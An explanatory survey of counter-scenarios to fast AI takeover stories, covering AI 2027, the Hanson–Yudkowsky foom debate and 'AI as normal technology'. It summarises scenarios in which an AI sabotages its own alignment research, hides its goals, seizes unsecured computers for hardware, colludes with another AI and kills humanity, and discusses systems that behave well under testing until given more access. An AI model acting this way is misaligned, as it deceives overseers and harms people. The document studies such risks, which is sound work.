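# Counter-scenarios to fast AI takeover stories: slow diffusion, defensive technology and adapting institutions

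## What fast takeover stories claim, and what counts as a counter-scenario

A fast takeover story describes, with dates, how AI systems take over the work of improving AI, become far more capable than people within a few years, and end up controlling or killing humanity. The main example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. A counter-scenario is a narrative, essay or economic model of the future whose author rejects at least one step of such a story and describes what happens instead. In some counter-scenarios AI spreads slowly, defences improve as fast as attacks, or governments adapt in time, while others still end badly, but more slowly.

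Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the writing of *AI 2027*. He and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it readable. Its argument is a short chain of steps, and the counter-scenarios are easiest to sort by the step each one addresses.

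### The chain of steps

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains its AI systems above all to do AI research, hoping to pull away from rivals who trail it by three to nine months. They express the resulting speedup as an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, where they put OpenBrain in early 2026, one week of research with AI help yields as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into performance. They attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to growing computing power, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

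In the scenario AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain has a system by March 2027 that can do any coding task its best engineer can do. The company runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because research also needs experiments and judgement about which ones to run. Later systems acquire that judgement, and the result is an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing improvement that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. It ends in superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

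| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the story | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's job in AI research, faster and in many cheap copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
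| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The authors estimated how long each interval would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortened the estimate by the speed-up they expected from AI. At a multiplier of 25, five years of human research takes about ten weeks. They also note that if ordinary research would hit diminishing returns and physical limits after ten years, a multiplier of 100 would bring researchers to the same limits in 36.5 days.

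In the story, Chinese spies copy the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of OpenBrain's best system in February 2027, and by late summer China's leading company is two months behind OpenBrain. Then OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging research into its own alignment, which means training it to behave in line with human values and expectations. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a narrow, checkable area the training could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 has developed its own goals and intends to build a successor that shares them. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop, knowing that stopping may give China the lead.

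In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4's successor proves so useful that officials let it into government, the military and industry. In 2029 it uses a peace deal as cover to merge with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. Robot factories spread across the world, and in mid-2030 the merged AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and builds new models that reason in readable English, so that people can catch them plotting. By April 2028 it has a superintelligence that seems aligned and, in the story, is aligned. This system makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, and prosperity follows. A committee of executives and officials holds the real power, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee ever gives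 it up.

*AI 2027* calls the technical assumptions behind its second ending optimistic and says that the ending is not a recommendation. On episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Eli Lifland why the story has two endings. Lifland said the team had tried for a while to write a good outcome that did not rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that they believed. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long pessimistic about advanced AI, is harsher. It treats the race ending as the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other.

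### Scenario, forecast and model

Despite its title, none of the three lead authors of *AI 2027* had 2027 as a median when it was published. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the three wrote with two of their critics, gives their medians for strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, including learning new tasks and working unsupervised. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025 Kokotajlo's was 2030, Lifland's 2035 and Larsen's 2033.

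The year 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year, which differs from the median when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives strong AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Newspapers that compared the old mode with a new median overstated how far the forecasts had moved back, as the AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The AI 2027 team was partly to blame, since it had not displayed its members' medians prominently. Alexander was franker in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and admitted that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028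 during the writing and that changing the dates would have been annoying.

A scenario describes one path, and each added detail makes it less likely to come true as written. Lifland told Filan that the team put perhaps a 10% or 20% chance on the particular goals they assigned to the AI. A writer who always chooses the likeliest next event can still produce an unlikely story. If each month carries a 3% chance of something extraordinary, that writer will never include an extraordinary event, although the chance of at least one in three years is about 67%.

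A forecast spreads probability over many paths, while a model calculates a result from stated assumptions. A careful forecaster adjusts the model's result for possible errors and omissions. The two variants of the team's 2025 model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being wrong or incomplete. In January 2026, working with a newer model, he put fully automated coding about a year and a half later than the model's result. He put AGI a year and a half earlier than the model's result because the model left out automated hardware research and automation in the wider economy.

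These pieces of work are more loosely connected in *AI 2027* than a reader might assume. Lifland said that the estimates of computing power went more or less directly into the story. The forecasts of dates and speeds came later and helped to space the milestones, but mostly they explained reasoning the team already had. A July 2025 revision moved the median of the timelines forecast back by a year and a half, but the dates in the story did not change. An error in the forecasting model therefore removes one reason to believe the story but does not show that the story is wrong. Likewise, a far-fetched episode in the story is poor evidence against the forecast.

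### How fast a "slow" takeoff is

Many counter-scenarios are called "slow takeoff", which is a misleading name. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people describe it both by its speed and by how many actors share in it. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence in *AI 2027* are moderate on that scale.

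The definition now in common use is narrower and comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A quantity growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The world economy now grows roughly 3.5% a year, so it doubles about every twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. World output could thus quadruple in five years and the takeoff would still count as slow under Christiano's definition.

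In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasts a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration. He argues for continuous acceleration because someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful one, and that version will already transform the economy and the balance of military power. "Slow" here means smooth, so a slow takeoff can still be fast in the everyday sense. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, it takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and at most another year to reach significantly superhuman systems.

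World output is also an awkward measure of takeoff speed. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up so little of the economy that output barely moves until the systems are close to transformative. That takeoff would fail Christiano's test for slowness despite the gradual technical progress. When two people disagree about whether takeoff will be slow, it helps to find out first whether they mean how long it takes, how smoothly AI improves, or how fast output grows.

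### Where the counter-scenarios break the chain

In some counter-scenarios, the story fails at its first step, the automation of research. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the critics who wrote the *Asterisk* essay with Kokotajlo's team, regard AI as a normal technology. In their view, its development depends on feedback from real use, and its effects arrive only as fast as people adopt it. This view also conflicts with an easily overlooked assumption in *AI 2027*, that governments, armies and firms quickly hand their work to the new systems.

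Others accept that AI will do much of the research but deny that capability will then jump. In scenarios of broad automation, AI changes the world mainly by doing ordinary jobs across the economy, and AI research is only one of them. Economists express a related doubt using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other, so adding many AI researchers achieves little if chips or experiments are scarce. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept part of this. In their scenario, by September 2027 there are 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at fifty times human speed, each better at AI research than any human, but algorithmic progress is only fifty times faster because computing power for experiments runs short. They disagree with the economists about how tight the bottleneck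 is, and this may be the most important dispute in the field.

The assumption that a single company leads depends heavily on that jump. If algorithmic progress runs 50 times faster than usual, a two-month lead equals about eight years of progress at the ordinary rate. If it runs only 1.5 times faster, the same lead equals three months, which a competitor can make up. Scenarios with gradual progress therefore tend to have many powerful actors. In the year-by-year narratives, these are several firms at similar levels. The economist Robin Hanson's version has an economy of brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains that can think and work as those people would.

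Other counter-scenarios leave the technology largely unchanged but vary how people respond to it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a future in which money for giant data centres becomes harder to raise, major incidents stay rare, and governments agree on a voluntary biosecurity framework. In this future, the race with China no longer settles every decision. Such scenarios differ from plans, which set out what people want to happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project itself now recommends an international deal under which development would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, but the project does not claim that governments will agree.

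One can reject the last step, the takeover, while accepting much of what comes before it. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, asks what happens if the defenders also have powerful AI. Writers on gradual disempowerment instead drop the sudden jump and keep the loss of control. In their scenario, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, so a slower story can still end badly.

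Much good criticism of *AI 2027* is not a counter-scenario, because it offers no alternative future. Suppose a critic proves that the trend used to forecast the superhuman coder cannot support a date of 2027. A takeover could still happen in 2031, in 2060, or never, and a government would prepare differently for each. Later events also couldn't show that the critic was wrong about where AI is heading, because the critic made no prediction about that. MIRI's reply is not a counter-scenario either, because it rejects the hopeful ending but accepts every step that leads to takeover.

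Besides criticism, Kokotajlo and colleagues asked for alternative scenarios and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. They argued that concrete public predictions let people judge years later who was right. They also asked for a sketch of about ten pages from Anthropic and OpenAI, which they believe are aiming for something like the slowdown ending.

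## The 2008 debate over sudden takeoff and Hanson's economy of brain emulations

Robin Hanson developed a counter-scenario long before Kokotajlo's team invited such scenarios. In late 2008, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the institute now called MIRI, debated on a shared blog whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. They called this "foom". MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

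Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both wanted some people to start thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that one hand-coded system would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### One project or a whole economy

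Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better ones and keeps the best for itself. Eventually its costs fall so low that it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. The team had the right ideas and a long head start, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that the outcome would have been much different even if the team had travelled forward in time to see modern software. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

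Hanson listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and they shrink when rivals can copy each other or have to buy from each other. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a condition he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. In his view, this feedback explained why human brains took over the world and the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart did not.

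Yudkowsky argued that the processes that produce improvements have so far hardly improved themselves. Scientists build on earlier science, but with much the same brains as the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own design would not be fixed in this way. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he illustrated the difference with interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains a constant amount *m* each year, so the total grows linearly, as *y* = *mt*. An investor who reinvests it gains in proportion to the total, so d*y*/d*t* = *my* and the total grows exponentially, as *e*^(*mt*). Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or improve very rapidly. Progress at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

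The equation alone does not support that conclusion because, as one reader objected beneath the post, *m* can take any value. Capability doubles in about 14 years if *m* is 0.05 a year, but in about seven weeks if it is 5. Yudkowsky needed separate reasons to expect a large value or a sudden jump, and he offered several. The most concrete was that an AI could suddenly gain far more hardware. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its next planned improvements, but then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made its research only ten times faster, the wait would drop to five years, and every later improvement would also run on the larger pool of computers. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate the course of such a takeoff, and he kept to the qualitative prediction.

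Hanson answered that if changes to the improver itself matter most, the biggest accelerations in past economic growth should coincide with such changes. Yet farming and industry each sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans did, and he did not believe that writing had caused farming or that a scientific way of thinking had been enough to start industry. Yudkowsky replied that changes to the improver are rare, that other innovations can also be huge, and that his claim was about what happens once recursion is added. This reply protects his theory from the historical record, but it also means he can't use that record to estimate how strong the effect would be.

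Yudkowsky had a better argument against Hanson's reliance on trends. Human thought was a main cause of past technological progress, and all of it ran on neurons of the same speed. Trends from that period are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if thought ran at a different speed. Hanson partly conceded this, giving a 25 to 50 percent chance that the historical pattern would not continue roughly as before.

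### The growth-mode calculation

Hanson had worked out that pattern in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The figures here come from his May 2000 revision. He described two million years of estimated world output as a few long periods, or modes, each with a steady doubling time. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was therefore about 246 times faster under farming than under foraging (224,000 ÷ 909), and about 144 times faster under industry than under farming (909 ÷ 6.3).

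If the next mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, would fall to 1.3 weeks (dividing by 246) or 2.3 weeks (dividing by 144). Hanson added a third ratio, from the growth of the largest animal brains before humans, which also gave about two weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67-million-fold in a year.

This agreement between the ratios depends on how one joins the modes. Hanson's preferred formula combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where a large *a* makes the switch sharp and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. He also tried adding the modes, which requires a fourth mode to fit the slow start of industry and leads to a very different forecast.

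| How the modes combine | Doubling times, oldest first | Ratios | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable formula | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years | 246 and 144 | 1.3 or 2.3 weeks |
| Simple sum | 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years | 267, 15 and 3.9 | About 3 weeks, 1 year or 4 years |

The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but their longest and shortest forecasts differ by a factor of about 160. Hanson's estimates also changed over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the work, he gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, in the abstract of the paper's later version, he claimed only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

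Two transitions between economies are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson had little data on the older one. For the period before 10,000 BC he had just two population estimates, one based on genetic evidence and an older one consistent with it. He later called the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*. The evidence for when the next transition would come is weaker still. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

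Hanson also tested both versions on data that stopped in 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold. The preferred version has probably done badly since 2000 as well. In that version, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when the formula sets growth at the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.7% a year. Actual world growth is nearer 3.5%.

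The growth record may also not divide into separate modes. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the long record looks more like continuous acceleration, with growth speeding up as the economy gets larger. If so, there are no jumps between modes from which to calculate ratios. Taken literally, though, such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Hanson fitted one that did so in 2004, with an average error of 10%. The record therefore supports a weaker claim than the two-week estimate. Growth has sped up enormously before, and it could do so again without any one group taking over the world.

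### The world of The Age of Em

Hanson thought he understood an economy of brain emulations, or ems, better than other possible faster economies. In his 2008 version, dozens of groups try to build an em once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade. When one succeeds, the news draws enormous investment to its rivals, and Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The first ems are too expensive to be useful, so developers try to simplify them without damaging their sanity. Sales begin when an em costs much less than the wage in some profession. Buyers then need months or years to reorganise around ems, while suppliers, regulators and leaks help competitors catch up.

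Wages fall because a company that can copy a good worker at will has no reason to pay much more than the cost of running one more copy. Competition pushes ems' pay towards subsistence, which for an em is mainly the rent on its hardware. Hanson noted that, depending on local politics, ems might be slaves, illegal workers or free people facing eviction for unpaid rent, but that this hardly affected his economic conclusions.

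His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes this society in detail. Most ems are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and they typically think much faster than humans. Some copies last only a few hours, long enough to finish one task. The economy doubles about once a month, which would multiply it by about 4,000 in a year. Ordinary humans cannot compete with ems for jobs, so they live on investments they already own.

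Hanson's scenario is a counter-scenario because rapid growth spreads across a whole economy, with many owners who need each other as customers and suppliers, and no single system gains control. Hanson expected self-interest to restrain the rich and powerful from wanton destruction, as he thought it always had. His transition is extremely fast, and might not count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition. Most of those alive work for bare subsistence, and ordinary humans lose their place in the economy.

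Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, doubted that many owners would remain. The first successful project could scan a few experts who share an ideology and run millions of copies of them. Human cartels tend to break up because their members want different things, but these copies would start with identical aims. Shulman also described a government that scans only loyal people, tests the copies exhaustively and regularly restores them from saved versions. Such a workforce could run the army and watch the population. Hanson's estimate of a one-year lead looks less reassuring if ems run a thousand times faster than people, because they would do a thousand years of work in that time. The lead would matter much less if the first ems were slow and expensive, as Hanson expected. How his scenario turns out therefore depends on how quickly ems become cheap and whether rivals get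 their own before then.

### What deep learning did to both positions

Neither man predicted the technology that arrived. Hanson guessed in 2008 that brain emulation was two to six decades away and would come before AI that people design directly, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than emulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* therefore treats Hanson's scenario as less relevant than it was and Christiano as now the leading defender of gradual takeoff.

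Yudkowsky expected a breakthrough in the theory of AI to make surprisingly modest hardware sufficient. He suspected that a midsize computer cluster, correctly programmed, could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person. Today's leading systems instead owe their abilities to training on vast amounts of data with vast computing power. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* suggested something similar at the time, namely that the program itself would be small, most of the mind would consist of learned numbers, and even the AI might struggle to understand and improve those numbers.

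Some of Yudkowsky's argument has held up well, however. A few general methods now produce systems that write prose, program computers and solve mathematical problems, with no separate theory for each skill. Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights fits the engineering better than it fits the underlying methods. Yudkowsky has since said that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. That counts against his account of how AI would develop, but it does not support the expectation that progress would be slow.

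Hanson did better on the structure of the industry. Many firms compete and learn from one another's published work and products, and a new generation of models requires enormous spending on hardware from outside suppliers. Hanson's 2008 list includes both copying and dependence on suppliers among the conditions that keep leads small. The high cost also makes it less plausible that a system could leap ahead on a modest cluster. Some of the windfall remains, because a company can use the hardware it bought to train a model to run many copies of it. Hanson's analysis of wages applies to those copies too, even if no one ever emulates a brain.

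Hanson's optimism about control applies less well to trained AI models. Ems begin as copies of particular people, and in the 2008 scenario the race starts in earnest with an em that is "clearly sane and cooperative". A trained model isn't a copy of a person, so its developers need other ways to find out what it will try to do. Having many competing owners would offer little protection if none of them could control their systems.

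The central disagreement remains open. Yudkowsky expected the real jump only when an AI could do AI theory about as well as human researchers, so years of competition between firms before that point do not refute him. He still considers it a strong prediction that AI will "go Foom" once it is well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, his benchmark for human brilliance, but he is less sure about anything below that.

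Hanson has remained much less worried. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into working on the risk, because people would know more about the problem later and the resources had other uses in the meantime. His university's list of his media appearances includes an August 2023 interview headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers".

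## AI as a normal technology: the argument from how past technologies spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, read history as evidence that even the most important technologies take decades to change how people live and work, whereas Hanson read it as a record of rare but enormous accelerations. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Its four parts cover the speed of AI's effects, the division of labour between people and AI, the risks, and policy. They expect the large effects to take decades, and they expect people to stay in control of AI and spend a growing share of their working time controlling it. They think drastic government action is unnecessary, and they want society to become better at absorbing shocks.

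Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the word to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to prescribe how to treat it. Slow adoption today supports the description and, more weakly, the prediction, but it can't settle how AI should be treated. Narayanan and Kapoor call their picture the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it.

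The fullest answer is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six theses. The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that today's judgements about what it cannot do will no longer matter. Some of the replies hold only if this forecast is right, but others would hold even if AI improved slowly.

### From a method to everyday use

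Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing methods such as large language models, developing products, and adopting those products. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck on the World Bank's website, Narayanan divides adoption into early use and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
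| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Unreliability and the last steps of turning a model into a product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

A high benchmark score is therefore evidence about only the earliest stage. Narayanan gives the example of an AI that passes the bar exam, although answering exam questions is not a lawyer's daily work.

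A further problem is the gap between capability, which is what a system can do, and reliability, which is how consistently it does it. An AI agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit*, a debate with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan observed that AI tools for writing research reports were more useful than agents that shop online, because writing a report involves no costly actions in the world. He wants researchers to measure reliability separately from capability.

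But the gap can narrow. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan joined three colleagues in May 2026 to examine Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

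Electrification is the main historical example of slow adaptation. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899. He wrote that someone in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Lighting and electric motors did not reach half of their potential users until the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a dynamo and left the rest of the machinery alone. The larger gains came when they gave machines their own motors, which let them rearrange the work. David attributed the delay largely to old plants that still worked and so were unprofitable to replace.

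This explanation supports the claim that big gains require reorganisation. It is less useful for predicting how long AI will take to produce those gains, because a company can run a chatbot on the computers it already has. Old habits, contracts and chains of command may delay AI as much as old buildings delayed the motor, but David's evidence does not show that they will.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a productivity gain of about 25% in the hours when people used it. If AI assisted every working hour at the same gain, productivity would be 25% higher. Spread over 25 years, that is about 0.9% a year, which is a large effect but far from explosive growth.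 The calculation assumes a fixed gain per hour, and growth could be much faster if better systems kept raising that gain.

The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters, rather than the average ones, set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. It also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session.

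The figures for doctors and lawyers do not rebut the argument about intensity, because a high share of users is compatible with few hours of use, and a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. The project's better reply is that the adopters who matter for its scenario are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own systems, so slow adoption in hospitals would not delay automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis. Their evidence about ordinary firms therefore supports a slow economic transition much more strongly than it counts against a fast concentration of power.

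### Safety and the speed of learning

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior and make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

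Safety also limits how fast developers can improve a product. AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improve through repeated practice too, but they took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely expand each round of driving much beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI must learn things that people do not yet know, since testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people.

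The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more data than people do, which may not be true of future AI. A commenter on its reply objected that new drivers may be adapting skills that evolution gave them, so data efficiency alone may not explain how quickly they learn.

The project is right that the past speed of self-driving need not hold in the future. But greater data efficiency helps mainly with learning a skill, rather than with proving that it is safe. If a system completes *n* independent uses without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about three million uses without a failure. People accept much less evidence from a teenage driver because they have long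 experience of other human drivers. Good simulations could reduce real-world testing, but someone would have to show that they were accurate.

These limits apply to products, but the fast takeover story begins inside a laboratory. The commentary *Lab vs. Life* asks whether researchers could develop AGI in isolation from the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will speed up as much as the volume of papers suggests. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. An analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects also found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to be automated gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

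The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but replies that smooth progress can still be very fast, as in Christiano's slow takeoff. The point about crowding is harder to dismiss, because thousands of copies of one model might crowd around the same ideas even more than human researchers do, but neither side measures the size of that effect. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reported in their newsletter that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research", citing what they called early evidence from two case studies. This evidence doesn't show what later agents will be able to do.

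Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, however, does not depend on research being slow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) restates it as the claim that a long causal chain separates new capabilities from their effects on society. Benefits and harms come from deployment, so people can intervene at many points along the chain. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor add that these limits *should* lie outside it.

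The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could remove such limits by other means, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. A crux between the two sides is whether AI companies can turn a research breakthrough into political influence before anyone reacts, which would make the chain short, or need permission for every gain in influence from people who can still refuse, which would make it long. Past technologies are poor evidence on this point because none of them could try to persuade people.

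### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They argue that different species don't fit on a single scale of intelligence, and that the right thing to measure is power, not intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People have gained enormous power through tools, and AI may become another such tool.

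The AI Futures Project answers the complaint that intelligence has no precise scale by citing a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. It is unclear whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger than both. Likewise, no one can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This rebuts the complaint about scale but not the argument about power, since a very intelligent system with no access to money, machines or people can do little. The remaining disagreement is about whether people would keep such a system without access.

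They also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. In his slides, Narayanan distinguishes tasks like chess, where people are limited by how much they can compute, from tasks like medical research, where they are limited by what anyone knows. He thinks most tasks are unlike chess. In the original essay, he and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when they work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

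The AI Futures Project accepts that luck limits how accurate forecasts can be but sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level. Human forecasting has improved since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually good forecasters and learned to combine their judgements, so the best performance of 1980 was not the maximum. This is a good reply to the claim that the limit is exactly at current human performance. But as a reader of the reply noted, small gains near the limit would not give AI overwhelming power. Athletic records, for example, keep improving without runaway growth.

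Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do less routine thinking and spend more time specifying what AI should do and checking the result. Narayanan compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined most work. He also cites radiology, where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and he does not think the growth is due to radiologists outperforming AI at some particular task.

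Narayanan and Kapoor rely for safety more on limits and checks around a system, which they call control, than on training it to have good values. Auditors test the system before release, monitors watch it in use, and operators give it only the access a task requires. They compare misuse to phishing, which email filters and secure browsers prevent better than restrictions on writing emails would. They also expect a system that misreads instructions to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with major ones.

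The AI Futures Project accepts control for early systems but says that relying on it against a hostile superintelligence is like choosing a good password to keep out Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. That comparison assumes the superintelligence whose existence is in dispute. Two other objections assume less. First, developers do not always run the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In 2025 xAI released an untested update to its Grok chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler", and the company restored the chatbot after a brief shutdown. Second, trying systems in minor jobs exposes clumsy ones better than deceptive ones. A system that understands why people are testing it could behave well until it gains more access, as Agent-4 does for a while in *AI 2027*. Control might still work against such a system, but a good record in minor jobs would not be enough to justify trusting it.

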